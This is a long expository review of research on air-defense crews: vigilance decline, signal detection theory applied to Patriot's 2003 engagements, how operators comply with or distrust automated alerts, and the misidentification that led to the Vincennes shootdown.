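Some of the best evidence against simple exhaustion comes from Fort Bliss, then the Army's center for air defense. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments there on about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees sat in soundproof booths facing a ring of 20 red lamps, which lit up one after another, and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. In one experiment they watched for 135 minutes without a break. Half had timepieces and knew when they would finish, and their detections rose by 18 percent in the final period. The others, who did not know how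 long was left, showed no such rise. The late improvement is hard to explain if the trainees had used up their mental resources. The exhaustion theory could still hold if those who knew the finishing time had been saving their effort, and they did do slightly worse than the others overall.

Bergum and Lehr thought motivation explained most of their results. Yet when they paid trainees 20 cents for each detection and deducted 20 cents for each miss, the money helped for only the first 20 minutes. After the payments stopped, these men did worse than men who had never received any.

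Newer work tends to support wandering attention as the explanation. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), the introduction to a collection of recent papers, cites two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline and the distraction that came with it. It also cites a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, who traced the decrement to changes in how readily people reported signals and how often they lapsed or guessed, not to a loss in the ability to tell signals apart. Still, neither Lupiáñez and his coauthors nor Klein and Feltmate think a single theory explains everything. The late improvement at Fort Bliss and the effect of event rate are hard to fit into one account.

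### From the booth to the control station

A Patriot crew works in very different conditions from the subjects of these experiments. Its members can talk to one another, and they have radios and other equipment to deal with. Real signals are also far rarer. The slowest rate at Fort Bliss was six signals an hour, while all the Patriot units in Iraq together engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month.

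More complicated displays have no consistent effect on the vigilance decrement. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but their subjects missed a fair number of signals throughout. A crew on a busy display might therefore show no decrement and still keep a poor watch.

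Practice may also help. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognize the signals almost without effort, and they then performed steadily for the whole session. This is encouraging for signals that always look the same, but practice may help less with mislabeled aircraft, whose appearance varies.

Published measurements from real air defense or naval watches are hard to find. They are also hard to make, because nobody can count missed targets without knowing what was out there. *Vigilance and Target Detection* includes one fairly realistic substitute, a 1989 experiment by Johnson and McMenemy in which American soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty and fired a simulated rifle at pop-up silhouettes. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets and reported feeling less vigorous and more tired. Johnson and McMenemy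 recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Field evidence also comes from the wartime submarine patrols that started the research on vigilance.

In a 2004 e-mail, Vane described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how to get crews to be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay highly vigilant for long. He adds that automation often gives operators less to do but more indicators to watch.

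Researchers since Mackworth have mostly studied the boredom. They have learned much less about the panic, which Hawley interprets as the crew's scramble to regain the picture of the situation they lost while the machine was in control. The National Academies chapter, on tank crews who might wait beside a battlefield for up to 72 hours before fighting, found very little research on how a sudden change from quiet to busy affects vigilance.

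It is also doubtful that the crews of 2003 failed at vigilance in Mackworth's sense. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the missile symbol and responded to it, but did not realize the symbol was wrong. Operators have to be alert to question a label, but an alert operator who trusts the label will still fire.

### What helps

Rest breaks have the most consistent support. In one of the Fort Bliss experiments, 20 trainees worked for 90 minutes without a break, while 20 others spent ten minutes outside the booth after each of the first two half hours. The rested group's performance stayed high and almost constant, while the other group's declined. Bergum and Lehr got much the same result at 24 signals an hour and at six. Much shorter breaks may be enough, since Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.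 On a real watch, someone else has to take over the console during a break.

Working with a partner helps if the two can share what they see. Pairs of trainees who were free to tell each other about signals also kept up a high level of detection for 90 minutes. Part of the gain comes from having two observers, since two people who each catch 70 percent of the signals independently will together catch 91 percent. Pairs who could talk about anything except the signals did not do significantly better than men working alone. Partners in these pairs tended to get similar scores, even though Bergum and Lehr had assigned them at random, so an operator's alertness may depend partly on who sits next to them.

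Supervision improved detection too. During a 135-minute session, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited some trainees about four times each. These trainees did better throughout than those who weren't visited, though their performance still declined. The visitor's rank made no significant difference. The visitors also pointed out missed signals and broke up the monotony, so the benefit may not have come from being watched. When Bergum and Lehr tested different combinations of rest, pairing and supervision, performance declined only slightly over 150 minutes, and no combination was clearly best.

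The evidence on feedback is mixed. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decrement. At Fort Bliss, trainees who saw a green light for each hit and a red one for each miss did somewhat better than those who got no feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 men in each group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

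Feedback is hard to give on a real watch for the same reason that misses are hard to count. Inserting artificial targets would avoid this problem and make signals less rare. Bergum and Lehr tried something similar, adding lights or loud tones that the trainees had to respond to, and found no benefit. But these additions looked and sounded nothing like the real signals, so the experiment tested whether more stimulation keeps people alert, not whether realistic artificial targets help.

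Realistic artificial tracks call for some caution. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were signals from 2 to 36 percent, people detected more signals as the share rose, but they also raised more false alarms. That might be acceptable on a submarine patrol, where a false alarm wastes some fuel and time. For a Patriot crew, a false alarm could mean firing at a friendly aircraft. The unit would also have to make sure that nobody could launch a real missile at an artificial track.

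Making the signal more noticeable may help as much as any change to the watch. When Bergum and Lehr replaced the ring of lamps with a meter whose needle swung to one side, trainees detected 95 percent of the signals, compared with 82 percent with the lamps.

None of these measures makes up for lost sleep. In a simulated radar task, Bergström and colleagues found that detections fell from 100 to 70 percent as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours. Sleep loss impairs people most in the early morning. Shortening sleep also does harm, as does moving a full eight hours of it several hours earlier or later, which is a problem for any watch schedule that keeps changing when a crew sleeps. These experiments did not compare particular military rotations, so we can't tell from them which is best. People awake for 40 hours were back to normal after four hours of sleep, and brief naps have helped aircrews.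 The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in the small hours, but the British review did not list fatigue as a contributory factor.

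## How is the ability to tell hostile from friendly measured?

Percentage correct is a poor measure of identification. If a Patriot crew in Iraq had treated every track as friendly when there were nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties, it would have been right 99.98% of the time and stopped none of the missiles. Percentage correct also doesn't show whether a crew's errors were missed missiles or shots at its own side.

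Researchers often use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the response criterion. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell signals from noise. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "signal". In air defense, hostile tracks are the signal and friendly aircraft are the noise.

### From radar receivers to human observers

*John Swets*, the Association for Psychological Science's profile of a founder of signal detection theory, traces the theory to radar experts of the Second World War, though the main papers came later. A radar receiver picks up random electrical noise as well as echoes, and a faint echo can look just like a burst of noise. Engineers usually gave a radar's range as a single number, as if it detected everything inside that distance and nothing beyond it. Marcum's *A statistical theory of target detection by pulsed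 radar* (1960), which reprints his 1947 and 1948 RAND reports, calculates the probability of detecting a target at any range.

His calculation depends on a threshold, the energy level above which the receiver reports a target. If the threshold is low, noise causes many false alarms, and if it is high, the radar misses faint echoes. Fehlner (1963), in *Improved Data for the Classical Determination of Radar Detection Range*, recomputed Marcum's results and gave an example of how strict the threshold may have to be. A radar checks many small cells of space in quick succession, and each check could produce a false alarm. The radar in Fehlner's example makes 100 million checks in about 2.8 hours. To have even odds of no false alarms in that time, it must keep the risk on each check to about seven in a billion.

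Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked more generally how an observer who receives a varying voltage can best decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. In their solution, the observer says "signal" when the likelihood ratio is high enough. This ratio is the probability of the observation if a signal is present divided by its probability if there is only noise.

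Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their ideas to the human senses. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analyzed how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), describes two experiments in which people knew exactly what signal to look for. Their choices tended toward those with the greatest expected gain. People at a display therefore seemed to have something like a receiver's threshold, which they could move depending on what was at stake.

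Fehlner was more cautious, and thought Marcum's results applied "at least partially" to trained radar operators, who were very good at finding targets in noise but used criteria that nobody understood well.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Calling a hostile track hostile is a hit, and calling it friendly is a miss. Calling a friendly track hostile is a false alarm, and calling it friendly is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hostile tracks that an observer calls hostile, and the false alarm rate is the share of friendly tracks that the observer calls hostile.

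The theory assumes that every track gives some amount of evidence of being hostile, and that this amount varies at random along a bell curve. Hostile tracks give more evidence on average, but the curves for hostile and friendly tracks overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

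A crew that fires on 90% of hostile tracks and 10% of friendly ones has a d' of about 2.6, and so does a crew that fires on 99% of hostile tracks and 41% of friendly ones. The two crews are equally good at telling hostile from friendly, but the second demands less evidence before firing. Judging them by only one of the two rates could make either crew look better than the other.

The best criterion depends on how common hostile tracks are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that an observer who wants the best average result should say "hostile" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a value called β:

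β = (friendly tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The number of friendly tracks divided by the number of hostile ones is the prior odds of noise. Each cost is the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one. If the curve for friendly tracks has its center at zero, the best cutoff on the scale of evidence is:

c = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

The best cutoff rises when attackers are rare and falls when misses are very harmful, and these effects can cancel. If friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 100 to 1 but a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cutoff is halfway between the curves, as it would be with equal numbers and equal harm.

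### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The 2003 figures are a useful illustration, though only the counts of missiles and sorties are real. Assume that the system looks at each object once and that d' is 4, which is very good. With equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, the system could label 98% of them correctly.

If both mistakes are equally bad, β is about 4,556 and the best cutoff is 4.11. The system then catches about 46% of the missiles and raises about one false alarm per 50,000 flights. The best policy lets more than half of the missiles through because aircraft are so common that a track just below the cutoff, although it looks a lot like a missile, is still more likely to be an aircraft.

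If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff falls to 2.95. At that cutoff, the system flags about 85% of the missiles but also about 64 friendly aircraft. The table also includes a cutoff halfway between the curves, which would be best if missiles and aircraft were equally common and both mistakes were equally bad.

| Cutoff | Missiles caught, of 9 | Friendly aircraft flagged, of 41,000 | Friendly share of everything flagged |
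|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 (equal costs) | 4.1 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 2.95 (a miss costs 100 times as much) | 7.7 | 64 | 89% |
| 2.00 (halfway, ignoring rarity) | 8.8 | 933 | 99% |

Patriot's actual record was better than any of these rows. It engaged all nine missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements were still wrong, a large share because there were so few real missiles. If there had been 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of its 902 engagements. With only nine missiles, Patriot would have needed a false alarm rate of about one in 450,000 sorties to keep the friendly share of its engagements below 1%.

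Nine missiles are too few to give a reliable estimate of Patriot's own d'. A hit rate of 100% makes d' infinite, so researchers usually adjust it by counting half a miss, which gives a d' of about 5.5 here. But a system that catches only 72% of missiles would still catch all nine about one time in 20, and with the same false alarm rate its d' would be about 4.5.

### Rules, warnings and better information

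Rules of engagement mostly reflect how serious each kind of mistake would be. For example, Patriot's looser self-defense rules for anti-radiation missiles lowered the criterion for any track labeled as one. Treating unidentified aircraft as hostile also lowers the criterion, while requiring positive proof of hostility raises it. None of these rules makes anyone better at telling friend from enemy. If d' stays the same, a stricter rule that saves friendly aircraft will also let more attackers through.

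A warning instead changes the odds that a track is a missile. Suppose that, in the example where both errors are equally bad, intelligence officers convince the crew that one track in ten will be a missile. The best cutoff falls from 4.11 to 2.55. If the warning is right, the crew will catch about 93% of the missiles. If it is wrong and the traffic is unchanged, they will flag about 220 friendly aircraft instead of one, even though they responded sensibly to the warning.

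For the same reason, a criterion low enough for a heavy missile attack was much more dangerous over Iraq, where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Raising d' takes better information. The Defense Science Board wanted IFF repaired and safe return corridors created for friendly aircraft. Flying down a corridor would give the crew some evidence that an aircraft was friendly, even if its transponder was dead. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) describes a similar choice for ground troops between querying a target's transponder and using a system that supplies the positions of friendly units.

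The RAF board wanted tighter missile criteria. If the software only required more extreme values of the measurements it already used, the decision criterion would rise but d' would not. Adding a useful new measurement could raise d' as well.

The required improvement might be large. A system would need a d' of about 6.9 to catch 99% of missiles with only about a one-in-ten chance of flagging even one friendly aircraft among 41,000.

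### How people handle rare targets

Even an ideal observer misses a larger share of targets as they become rarer, because the best criterion rises. Landy cites evidence that people also choose the criterion badly when signals are much rarer or much more common than noise. His example is an airport baggage screener. Bombs are extremely rare, which favors a high criterion, but missing one could be disastrous, which favors a low one. A missile defense crew has the same problem, but its false alarms can lead to firing on a friendly aircraft, not just searching a bag.

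An operator who has seen only friendly tracks for weeks may therefore come to demand too much evidence of an attack. In the vigilance experiments, people likewise reported fewer signals when signals were rarer. But the Patriot crews of 2003 do not seem to have made this mistake, perhaps because they relied more on the software's labels than on their own experience of mostly friendly tracks.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested how well soldiers adjust their identity judgments to the bias of an automated aid. Twenty-eight soldiers looked for human targets in a virtual environment, in daylight and at night, with and without software that pointed targets out. The software was sometimes more likely to detect hostile targets and sometimes more likely to detect friendly ones, so a cue was also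 a hint about identity. The software helped soldiers find targets, especially at night. They were also better at telling friend from enemy when the software had cued the target. Their criterion for calling a target hostile shifted with the software's bias, but not enough to make full use of the hint.

If air defense operators behave similarly, telling them that the odds have changed will not make them adjust fully. They may well not behave similarly, because a soldier looking at a human figure has a very different task from an operator reading a track.

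In another combat identification experiment, researchers made the cues to a contact's identity less certain. Participants' sensitivity did not change, but their criterion did. They seem to have demanded much more evidence before calling a contact an enemy when the cues for friends were uncertain, and slightly less when the cues for enemies were. This is mildly encouraging, since they became most careful when they were most likely to mistake a friend for an enemy.

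People may also shift their criterion for poor reasons. In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, participants labeled faces as friends or enemies, and the researchers scored how well they distinguished between the insignia. In the control group, angry and neutral faces biased responses in opposite directions, for men and women and for both Arab and European faces. A crew judging radar tracks could be similarly biased by some other detail that is a poor guide to identity.

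### Where the theory fits air defense badly

Swets, Shipley and colleagues acknowledged in *Signal Detection by Human Observers* that the early experiments used "highly idealized situations". Conditions in air defense are very different.

Threat comes in degrees. An airliner is neither friendly nor hostile in the military sense, and an enemy patrol aircraft may be hostile without being about to attack. A missile falling toward empty desert is much less dangerous than one falling toward a city. A single ratio for weighing missed threats against mistaken attacks cannot cover all of these cases, and there is no agreed figure for how many missed missiles are as bad as one destroyed airliner.

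The assumption of one look per flight is also wrong. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot's possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If each of one million looks carried an independent one-in-50,000 risk, the campaign would have produced about 20 false alarms. But repeated looks are not independent, because a dead transponder fails to answer every query. The crew therefore learns little more from the tenth unanswered query than from the first.

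Faults like this also make the bell curves suspect. A false alarm rate of one in 50,000 depends on the extreme end of the curve, where there is very little data. The 2003 errors also had causes outside the ordinary variation between flights. The Tornado probably had a transponder failure, and the F/A-18 shootdown may have begun with a track that had no object behind it. The bell curves could describe ordinary flights very well and still badly underestimate how often such errors happen.

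An enemy creates another difficulty because, unlike electrical noise, he can deliberately mislead the crew. He can use decoys, which Fehlner left out of his calculations, or fly like an airliner, to make the curves overlap more. He can also learn what a crew treats as harmless and attack that way, so a criterion that once worked may stop working.

Finally, the simple theory covers one decision made on fixed evidence, while a track keeps changing as the crew watch. In other versions of the theory, the observer can also choose to look again, at a penalty. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the track had been a real missile.

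## When do crews follow the machine's alerts, and when do they ignore them?

By the time an air defense crew looks at a track, the software has usually labeled it, attached a warning, or left it unmarked. A crew that accepts whatever the software reports is using the software's criterion instead of its own, so it matters what makes people accept or reject an automated alert.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

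Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, argued in 2001 and 2004 that people can depend on a warning system in two ways. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when an operator turns to a track as soon as the software flags it. Reliance is taking no action when the system is silent, as when an operator leaves the unflagged tracks alone and attends to the radio.

In theory, compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent) depend on different kinds of error. False alarms give operators a reason to doubt the next alert, so they should mainly reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect). If a system never misses, its silence is safe no matter how many false alarms it raises. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they give operators a reason to doubt silence. Operators will then keep checking the raw data, which leaves them less attention for other work.

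In Patriot's automatic mode, the crew complies with a missile label by doing nothing, so a crew that can't decide ends up complying.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge showed a failure, which it did in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from an automated aid and knew beforehand what kind of errors, if any, it would make. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials.

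| Aid | Seconds to respond to a failure that the aid announced | Sensitivity (d') over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. People with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as people with the perfect one. They were also sensibly wary when it gave no alert, and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms made people much slower to respond, presumably because they checked the gauge first, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

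The false alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. Even before any alert, people with the false-alarm-prone aid controlled the ball worse than people with the perfect aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge. They didn't need to watch it, since their aid never missed a problem.

Each group had only about eight people, and this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. People may therefore have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert that was almost certain to come, not because they distrusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that the early looks hadn't made anyone's decisions faster. They also suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to distrust the whole aid. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV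 Flights*, fits this suggestion. False alarms drew people's eyes toward the raw readings and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

How noticeable the errors are can't be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with cues marked "target" or "no target". They learned after every answer whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. The "no target" cues were always 90% correct. Students used them when 95% of the "target" cues were correct, but gave them almost no weight when only 75% were.

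This doesn't mean designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task like flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less but did better at the flying task. They may have felt safer ignoring the traffic display when it was silent, as Meyer's theory predicts.

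### How unreliable is too unreliable?

Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when it was right less than about 70% of the time. The aid's reliability mattered more when people were busy, probably because they depended on it more. The 60%-reliable aids in the gauge experiment fit this estimate on average, although people did not do significantly worse with the miss-prone aid than with no aid.

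For air defense, a 70% reliability target is misleading because threats are so rare. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and the software correctly labels 99% of hostile tracks and 99% of friendly ones. It is 99% reliable, but it flags about ten friendly aircraft for every hostile one. When it doesn't flag a track, it is wrong only about once in 99,000 times.

A designer who fears a missed attack may lower the threshold for an alert. With the same sensor, catching 99.9% of hostile tracks would mean flagging about 6% of friendly ones, and only one alert in 61 would be true. The crew would then have much less reason to comply.

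People seem to notice how often alarms are true. James Bliss and his colleagues found in 1995 that about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, while the rest tended to respond to all of them or none. This matching is usually a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. If one alert in 11 is true, a crew that matches this rate and can't tell the alerts apart will, on average, ignore ten of every 11 real attacks.

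Professionals may handle false alarms better if they have other information. In 2009, Wickens, Rice and others examined 495 collision warnings at American air traffic control centers, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the warning came.

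Air traffic controllers know the flight plans and can talk to the pilots, so they can judge for themselves whether a warning is true. An isolated Patriot battery has much less information for checking a warning. The study is therefore good evidence that false alarms don't always produce a cry-wolf effect, but weak evidence that they wouldn't in a Patriot crew.

### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two ways of using automation badly. Misuse is relying on automation when that isn't warranted, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do in the situation at hand. On this view, raising trust is as likely to do harm as good unless trust was too low to begin with.

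Crews also have to calibrate their trust to each type of label. A Patriot crew might be right to trust the ballistic missile label, which was correct nine times out of ten in Iraq, and wrong to trust the anti-radiation missile label as much. Factors other than reliability also affect trust. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a review of military human-machine teams, lists emotion, personality, past experience and organizational culture among them.

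Complacency is a form of misuse in which people monitor a system less closely than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and two colleagues produced it in a flight simulator in 1993. People who also had other tasks missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did well. This suggests that consistent reliability makes people inattentive mainly when they have other tasks, as they do most of the time on a busy watch.

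Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Complacency and automation bias overlap, but an operator can watch a display closely and still be biased by its labels.

Disuse occurs just as readily in the laboratory. In the experiment with blurred images, the better cues had a d' of 3.03 on their own. Students who could use both these cues and the images reached only 2.33, even after practice. They would have done better to follow every cue, but they sometimes overruled the cues with their own much weaker judgment.

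### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Infantry identification aids use a device on one soldier's rifle to query a transponder on another soldier's helmet. They share a weakness with the IFF equipment of a ship or battery, which is that no reply means only "unknown". Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people use this ambiguous signal and whether telling them how reliable it is helps.

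Twenty-four participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was.

Counting shots doesn't reveal how much people rely on the signal, because someone who shoots after an "unknown" signal may be following it or may have recognized an enemy by sight. The researchers instead used the response criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before shooting. Someone who uses the signal well should need less further evidence when "unknown" usually means an enemy, so the shift in the criterion indicated how much weight people gave the signal.

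Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief did not correlate directly with reliance. An operator might therefore know how reliable the aid is and not act on that knowledge. However, with only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest correlation between belief and reliance.

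*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes the Canadian research project that included the experiment. A later experiment in the project compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants were better at telling friend from enemy when a graphic visibly degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's identification and reliability instead of showing them separately.

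Soldiers can rely on a signal appropriately and still kill friendly troops. If nine in ten "unknown" signals come from enemies, a soldier who can't see the target well may have good reason to shoot, but one time in ten the target will not be an enemy.

A larger difficulty is that nobody in the field knows how reliable the aid is. The researchers could state its reliability because they had set it themselves. In combat, the reliability of "unknown" depends on how many friends and enemies are nearby. Suppose that 2% of friendly transponders fail and every enemy shows as "unknown". Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, about 98% of "unknown" signals will come from enemies. Among 1,000 friends and one enemy, fewer than 5% will. A soldier who learned the first figure in training would be badly wrong to apply it in the second case, even though the equipment is identical. Patriot crews in Iraq faced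 something like the second case.

Users who know about a flaw can't necessarily compensate for it. Bryant and Smith (2011) found that a ten-second delay in a display of friendly positions greatly reduced the display's value, whether or not users knew about the delay.

Tests with real weapons are scarce. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes one in which 12 soldiers used an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable while firing at targets. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect how many enemy targets they missed, but with so few soldiers, the test could have detected only a large difference.

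### Patriot crews and the opposite error

Before 2003, Patriot crews had little chance to learn how far to trust the system, because their training left out the misclassified tracks seen in tests. Hawley lists misuse of automation as a major contributor to the friendly-fire incidents and says that long periods of success can lull operators into skipping checks they should make. Parasuraman found a similar pattern in the simulator.

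Automation bias only partly explains the loss of the Tornado, however, because the crew did look for other evidence. The lack of a reply to the IFF query seemed consistent with the missile label. A crew with better-calibrated trust would have known that a friendly aircraft could produce both, but it would still have needed a way to tell whether it was facing a friendly aircraft or a missile.

The cry wolf effect doesn't fit the evidence from Iraq very well. A reporter traveling with one battery said its screens showed missiles that did not exist. If so, crews had some reason to become skeptical of alerts. Yet two batteries reported the false missile that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, and their battalion prepared to engage it. The crews' training may have outweighed their experience of false alerts, or they may have felt that ignoring a possible missile was too dangerous.

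Too little trust can also get people killed, and Hawley warns against supervising "too closely on-the-loop" during a large missile salvo. Commanders can also cause disuse by restricting a crew that trusts its equipment. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took control of every Patriot shot. Hawley judges that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews would often have had too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction was never tested.

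The Navy could have a similar problem. Montgomery argues that its crews learn in peacetime to trust human judgment over the machine, but would have to trust the machine to survive a sudden attack. She illustrates how distrust could lose a ship with a fictional destroyer whose crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. The story doesn't show how likely such a loss is, but it raises the question of whether crews could start to trust the machine within seconds after years of distrusting it. Montgomery thinks they would need to find the system predictable and be able to trace how it reaches its decisions.

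### Do graded alerts and displayed confidence help?

An ordinary alert doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A graded alert has several levels, so a track just over the threshold looks different from one far beyond it. In the example of nine missiles among 41,000 flights, suppose the software gave a caution at the lower cutoff of 2.95 and an urgent warning at 4.11. The urgent warnings would cover about four missiles and one friendly aircraft. The cautions would cover nearly four more missiles and about 63 friendly aircraft.

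The crew could then comply with most of the urgent warnings and check the cautions more closely, which it couldn't do if all the alerts looked alike. But almost half of the missiles that the software detected would be among the cautions, where only about one track in 19 is a missile. Grading therefore helps only if the crew has enough time and information to tell those missiles from the other tracks.

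The experimental evidence is mixed. Robert Sorkin and two colleagues reported in 1988 that alarms showing how likely a signal was could help people divide their attention between tasks. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* found that three levels of traffic warning were no better than two.

The Canadian results suggest that people can use displayed confidence, especially when it is part of the identification symbol. But it has a similar limit, because the software can only calculate confidence from the possibilities its designers considered. If the software's criteria are too broad, or if it treats interference as a real object, it may display high confidence in a false label. An accurate confidence figure would also have to reflect how many friendly aircraft were in the area.

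Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues reported in 2003 that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes began to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, but also increased unwarranted trust. Knowing why an aid fails may make people feel that they understand it without making them better at spotting its next failure.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people used automated advice better when they were shown more about how the aid worked, but feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not make their decisions about when to use the advice more accurate. What people say about trust can also be a poor guide to what they do. In an experiment with augmented-reality markers on vehicles, the type of error strongly affected participants' performance but had much less effect on the trust they reported. A unit that checked calibration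 with a questionnaire could therefore miss such effects on performance.

After Iraq, the Army went beyond disclosure and now teaches operators how to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts a label. An operator who doubts a label can therefore check it if there is enough time.

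## How do air-defense officers decide whether a track is a threat?

An operator who checks a doubtful label still has to decide what the track is. Research on this decision began largely because of a case in which the crew reached the wrong conclusion even though the computer had the right data.

### What the Vincennes inquiry found

In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) compared the data tapes from USS Vincennes with the testimony of its crew. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from takeoff until two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was inside its assigned air corridor and answering IFF queries in Mode III, as airliners do. Yet at least four people in the combat information center believed it was losing altitude as it approached the ship.

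The mistake began about three minutes after takeoff, when the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply with a code that Iranian F-14s used. He had set his IFF equipment to query the area around the airport at Bandar Abbas, and that area did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. The reply, which never appeared again, may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

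The crew had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had recently moved some to Bandar Abbas, another American ship had warned one away the day before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to aim the other.

As the airliner came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that it was descending and speeding up. He repeated this in every pause on the voice circuit, eventually shouting. His own display would have shown the altitude rising. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same information on his console, but he passed on the reports without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.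 Captain Will Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, relied on this officer. Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner and about four minutes after he first heard of it.

The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, endorsed an expert's explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already certain that an aircraft is attacking may reject information that doesn't fit and misperceive other information so that it does. This is plausible, but nobody could test it after the event, and the same expert also blamed fatigue and the stress of combat. Three other people supported the petty officer's account, but their agreement is weak evidence because they may simply have heard him.

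It is also unclear how much the false reports affected Rogers's decision to fire. Crist thought that the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe doubted that the first had decided the matter, because it came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers made his decision. The error persisted after the engagement, when Crowe himself at first told the public that the airliner had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

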